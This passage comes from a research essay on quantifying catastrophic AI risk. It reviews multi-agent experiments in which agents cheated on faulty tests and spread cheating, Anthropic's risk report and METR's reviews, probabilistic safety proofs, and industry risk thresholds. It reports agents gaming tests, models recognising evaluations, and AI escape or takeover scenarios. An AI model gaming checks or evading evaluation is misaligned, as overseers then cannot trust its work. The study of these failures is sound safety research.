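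The results depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, 84 successes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3.5%. In the networks, agents often cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 followed the rule on the second. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second.

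Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents sometimes cheated without a planted example, though. When their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, and 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. When the instructions left that sentence out, only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated if they had no earlier work to look at.

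Developers can test whole groups, but then each group counts as one trial. Vaid's 3,072 agents were in 12 networks, so they count as only 12 trials. Even if all 12 had behaved perfectly, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of networks that misbehave would have been about 22%.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Companies therefore combine tests with other evidence and judgement. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the models it had in July was low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company's previous rating was "very low" and that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse.

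Part of Anthropic's case is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which people deliberately trained misaligned models, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and its tests of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

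The combined strength of the four reasons depends on how independent they are. If they were independent and each reduced the odds of hidden misalignment fivefold, together they would reduce the odds 625-fold. But if the earlier models also recognised tests, for example, two of the reasons would share a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its case that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

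METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

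The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned AI that speeds up AI research and for which METR had much more access. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

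Limited capabilities are a good reason to think that a particular model is safe, but they are little evidence that its successors will be. A more capable model would need a different safety argument, and Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

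## Whether a tiny error probability is enough when human survival is at stake

Anthropic rated the risk from its July models as low, which leaves open how low is low enough. A probabilistic proof can give a specific error probability, such as 2^-100, but that figure applies only if the argument behind it is sound. People are wrong about whether arguments are sound far more often than once in 2^100 times.

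Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as a formula. Let X mean that a catastrophe happens, and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A risk calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. In one example, a report puts this probability at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these two figures gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report calculated.

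Putting 2^-100 in place of one in a billion barely changes the total:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.001 in a million |
| 2^-100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.000 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2^-100 | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Ord and colleagues checked their figure of one in 1,000 against retraction rates. By one estimate, biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument that an AGI is safe would be newer than most, and part of it would concern human values, so a 10% chance that it is flawed does not seem especially pessimistic.

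The risk if there is a flaw is harder to estimate. A flawed proof doesn't make a system dangerous, so a natural starting point is the risk people would have assigned without the proof. If that was 10%, a proof with a 10% chance of a flaw reduces the risk to about 1%, and reducing the soundness error can't lower it further. Fourteen coin tosses would lower the risk nearly as much as 100, since 2^-14 is about 0.006%. If the AI system helped to write the specification, the risk given a flaw should be higher than 10%, because a hostile system might have planted the flaw.

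Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a risk estimate, but when the calculated risk is 2^-100, almost any other estimate would be higher.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is general background knowledge, the model applies it to a particular case, and the calculations produce numbers from the model. Each has failed in serious work:

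- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.
- **Model:** Physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model neglected the decay of lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, over a hundred times too young, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

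In the proof about the heated tank, the calculation is 0.8 × 20 + 3 = 19. The model includes the claim that disturbances add at most 3 degrees a minute. The theory includes the physics of heat and, less obviously, the assumption that a tank within 20 degrees of its target is safe.

The argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculations are all good enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct. The whole argument then has an 84.6% chance of being sound. If a computer checks every step and removes all doubt about the calculations, that chance rises only to 85.5%.

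Machine checking is still worth having. A proof checker would have rejected the flawed 2025 theorem about debate. But it doesn't correct errors in the theory or the model. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026), which argues strongly for proofs, acknowledges both limits: the definitions may fail to capture what people mean by safety, and the program in the proof may be safe when the deployed system is not. In the discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, a commenter with experience of provable security in cryptography writes that, even after decades of research, proofs in that field are sometimes wrong, as are definitions of "secure".

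### Independent arguments and the Large Hadron Collider

Any argument for safety might be flawed, including a new one. Ord and colleagues argue that adding another argument never eliminates the doubt, but does reduce it if the new argument is independent of the others. People can accept the remaining doubt once it is small enough for the stakes.

Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would consume the Earth. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against this:

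- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay almost at once.
- Cosmic rays would make the same black holes naturally. Those could be harmless while the collider's were dangerous only if black holes shed their electric charge quickly, and black holes that don't decay probably wouldn't do that either.
- If they did shed it, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

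A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the matter. Suppose people would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the safety case was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, had to be less than 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety case in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low.

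The published analysis gave no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40, which is about eight billion times smaller than 2^-100. Such a figure assumes that the physics is right, so it adds almost nothing to an argument whose weakest point is that assumption.

People have already relied on a faulty safety argument for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Its safety analysis put one risk to the Earth below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would imply a 0.3% chance of a mistake. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found one. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although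 nobody would be around to observe anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was safe as far as anyone knows.

Independent arguments are harder to get for AI. If three arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, independently of each other, all three fail 0.1% of the time. If half of each argument's 10% comes from the same wrong specification, all three fail about 5% of the time. A second proof from the same specification therefore helps very little. It would be better to combine a proof about the system with evidence that it cannot take power, and with an off switch that works even if the proof is wrong.

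Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. This reply doesn't work for AI, because people have described several ways it could destroy the world. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the reported one in a billion at face value, the overall estimate is still about one in 10 million.

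### Small risks over a long time

A 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, if it continues for a century, gives a chance of at least one catastrophe of 1 - 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If five developers each impose an independent risk of that size, the chance is about 39%. To keep the chance of catastrophe below 1% over a century, the combined risk from all developers must be at most about one in 10,000 a year.

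*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) does this calculation with hazard rates. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. The monthly hazards add up to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 - e^-H. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%, slightly below 12% because a catastrophe can happen only once.

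The same formula applies to large risks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which developers race to superintelligence in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to an average hazard of about 0.077 a month. In the scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 40% if the government caps each company's risk and outside assessors estimate that risk. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody is proposing 40% as an acceptable level.

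The risk from a possible flaw in a proof accumulates differently from a yearly hazard, because a specification is either right or wrong and stays that way. Suppose the specification has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. The risk in the first year is again 0.1%, but over a century it is about 6.3%, and it can never exceed 10%. Each safe year is also slight evidence that the specification was right, unless the system is waiting for an opportunity. But if developers rewrite the specification for every new system, each version brings a new chance of error, and the total risk is no longer limited to 10%.

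### Insuring a product that could end humanity

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* offers a commercial argument for accepting a failure rate of 2^-100. Paraphrasing Rabin, Carlson suggests that a developer could market safe AGI with that failure rate because the rigorously calculated odds would make it insurable.

Insuring against an error in a probabilistic proof makes sense for prime numbers. Suppose a bank would lose $10 million if a number it bought as prime turned out to be composite. If the probability of error is 2^-100, the fair premium is about 8 × 10^-24 dollars. A real insurer would charge much more, because a software bug or, as Rabin noted, a machine error is far more likely than the test being wrong by chance. Insurers have to price the overall risk, which nobody has rigorously calculated for AGI.

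More importantly, insurance can't pay out after extinction, because there would be nobody to make a claim or pay it. Insurance spreads losses from the few people who suffer them to the many who don't, without preventing them, and extinction would leave no one in the second group. Even a catastrophe that people survived could bankrupt every insurer at once, so a policy might pay nothing.

If each of 8 billion lives is valued at roughly $10 million, the fair premium for insuring against the loss of them all would be about $800 trillion at an overall risk of 1%, several times what the world produces in a year. At a risk of 2^-100, it would be far less than a cent. Whether the product looks insurable therefore depends almost entirely on whether the insurer believes the argument for the lower risk.

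Compulsory insurance could still be useful for smaller harms, since an insurer would want to inspect a system before covering it. But insurance and lawsuits both require someone to establish who caused the harm. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro expects AGI to make liability regulation obsolete because it could bypass cybersecurity, hide where an action came from and act strategically. Omohundro would replace liability with contracts whose terms are mathematically provable, but this still leaves open whether the terms are the right ones.

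### Accepted risks in aviation, nuclear power and AI

Other industries have had to decide how much risk of disaster to accept. In aviation, the current guidance is the US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*. For nuclear power, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) proposed two limits for judging changes to existing reactors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the British nuclear thresholds. Stuart Russell gives the figure for AI in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025).

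| Field | Event | Level |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that kills several people, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | A large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death, "unacceptable" above this level | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
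| UK nuclear power | Death, "broadly acceptable" below this level | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| AI (Russell) | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, presumably per year |

The unit of an error probability matters as much as its size. An AI system that ran continuously and met the aviation standard would have about a one-in-114,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A million independent copies, each meeting the same standard, would together cause a catastrophe about every six weeks on average.

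Russell starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in 10 million per year and argues that extinction should be 10 to 100 times rarer. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those factors correspond to a risk of about 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. The starting point is open to question, because the American limit for core damage is a thousand times looser than Russell's. With that limit, the same reasoning would still make AI 100 to 1,000 times too dangerous.

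A country can also recover from a core meltdown and learn from it. Regulators can revise their limits afterwards, but nobody could revise a limit on the risk of extinction after it proved too loose. Regulators also revise their limits without an accident. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new reactor rule changed an earlier proposal on health objectives and expanded its language on alternative ways of assessing risk.

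No government has adopted a figure like Russell's. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate even for ordinary high-risk AI, and calls for public deliberation because engineers have no authority to choose the number. AI companies use various baselines, and some measure marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to existing risk. This can hide a rising total, since ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6.

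It may also be impossible to measure whether a system meets a limit. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers limits on risk more principled than limits on capabilities, but harder to evaluate. An OECD article also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in a discussion at the AI Action Summit saw difficulties in setting limits for AI like those for aircraft and reactors. Aviation has decades of accident records, and testing an AI system cannot substitute for such records when the failure is extremely rare or the system can recognise a test.

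### The dispute over the standard of proof

The strictest position is that nobody should build superintelligence without a proof that it is safe. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* calls a program safe if it commits no violation on any input after any number of steps. Testing cannot establish that, so the paper concludes that only a proof can assure safety in this sense. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) says that requiring proofs before launch is in the spirit of the precautionary principle, but notes that a proof gives high confidence, not a guarantee.

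Others would accept numbers or other evidence, but only under a very demanding standard. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that any catastrophic failure rate above zero should be presumed unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise, and that worse possible harms call for stricter evidence. NDTV reports that Russell has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. According to Fortune (2026), he also believes that the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but cannot alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, a strict standard will work only if governments impose it on everyone.

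*Upper bounds on tolerable risk* compares risk limits in many industries and argues that people are too comfortable with extinction risks far higher than the risks they accept for a single building. One example is the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose one-in-16 (about 6%) chance of collapse per year was unacceptable. Christiano's estimate of the chance of AI takeover within a year is higher, at about 10%.

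Regulators can require risk to be below some limit, as in aviation, without requiring certainty. The common objection that certainty is never available therefore rules out only a requirement of zero risk. A more serious problem is that the evidence may not exist until after the dangerous step. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that developers show that risk is below a set threshold, but also says that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training. Taken literally, these positions together would forbid training such models. Regulators could instead require separate approvals for training in isolation and for release, but this assumes that a system can't escape during training.

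Delay could also lead to deaths, because about 60 million people die each year and a superintelligence that shared people's values might prevent many of those deaths. If it would prevent a tenth of them, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. By this estimate, it makes sense to wait while the risk is several percent and research is reducing it, but not to wait even a year to reduce the risk from 0.05% to 2^-100.

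Anyone who gives weight to future generations will want to wait longer. Ord and colleagues suggest that losing those generations may well be the greatest part of the harm. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* adds that humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence might avert. I find this a persuasive reason not to rush, although it will not console someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure.

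Another objection is that the numbers mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores different pathways to catastrophe but states that the scores provide no calibrated probability, which would require an explicit model and evidence for it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. A legal limit of one in a billion might only lead companies to produce arguments that end in that figure. Even *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, which favours great caution, opposes regulation that calls for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

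*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that people often have to act on rough estimates. Engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were right, though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper also considers "Pascal's mugging", the worry that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by alleging a big enough disaster, and answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. So rough numbers may be enough to show that a risk is too high, even when they are much too rough to show that it is below one in a billion.

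The FAA similarly regards a calculation alone as generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, and it separately requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe. The equivalent for AI would be not relying on any single specification, proof or off switch to prevent a catastrophe. This rule is demanding because the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. If a superintelligence could defeat several safeguards by the same means, they would count as one safeguard.
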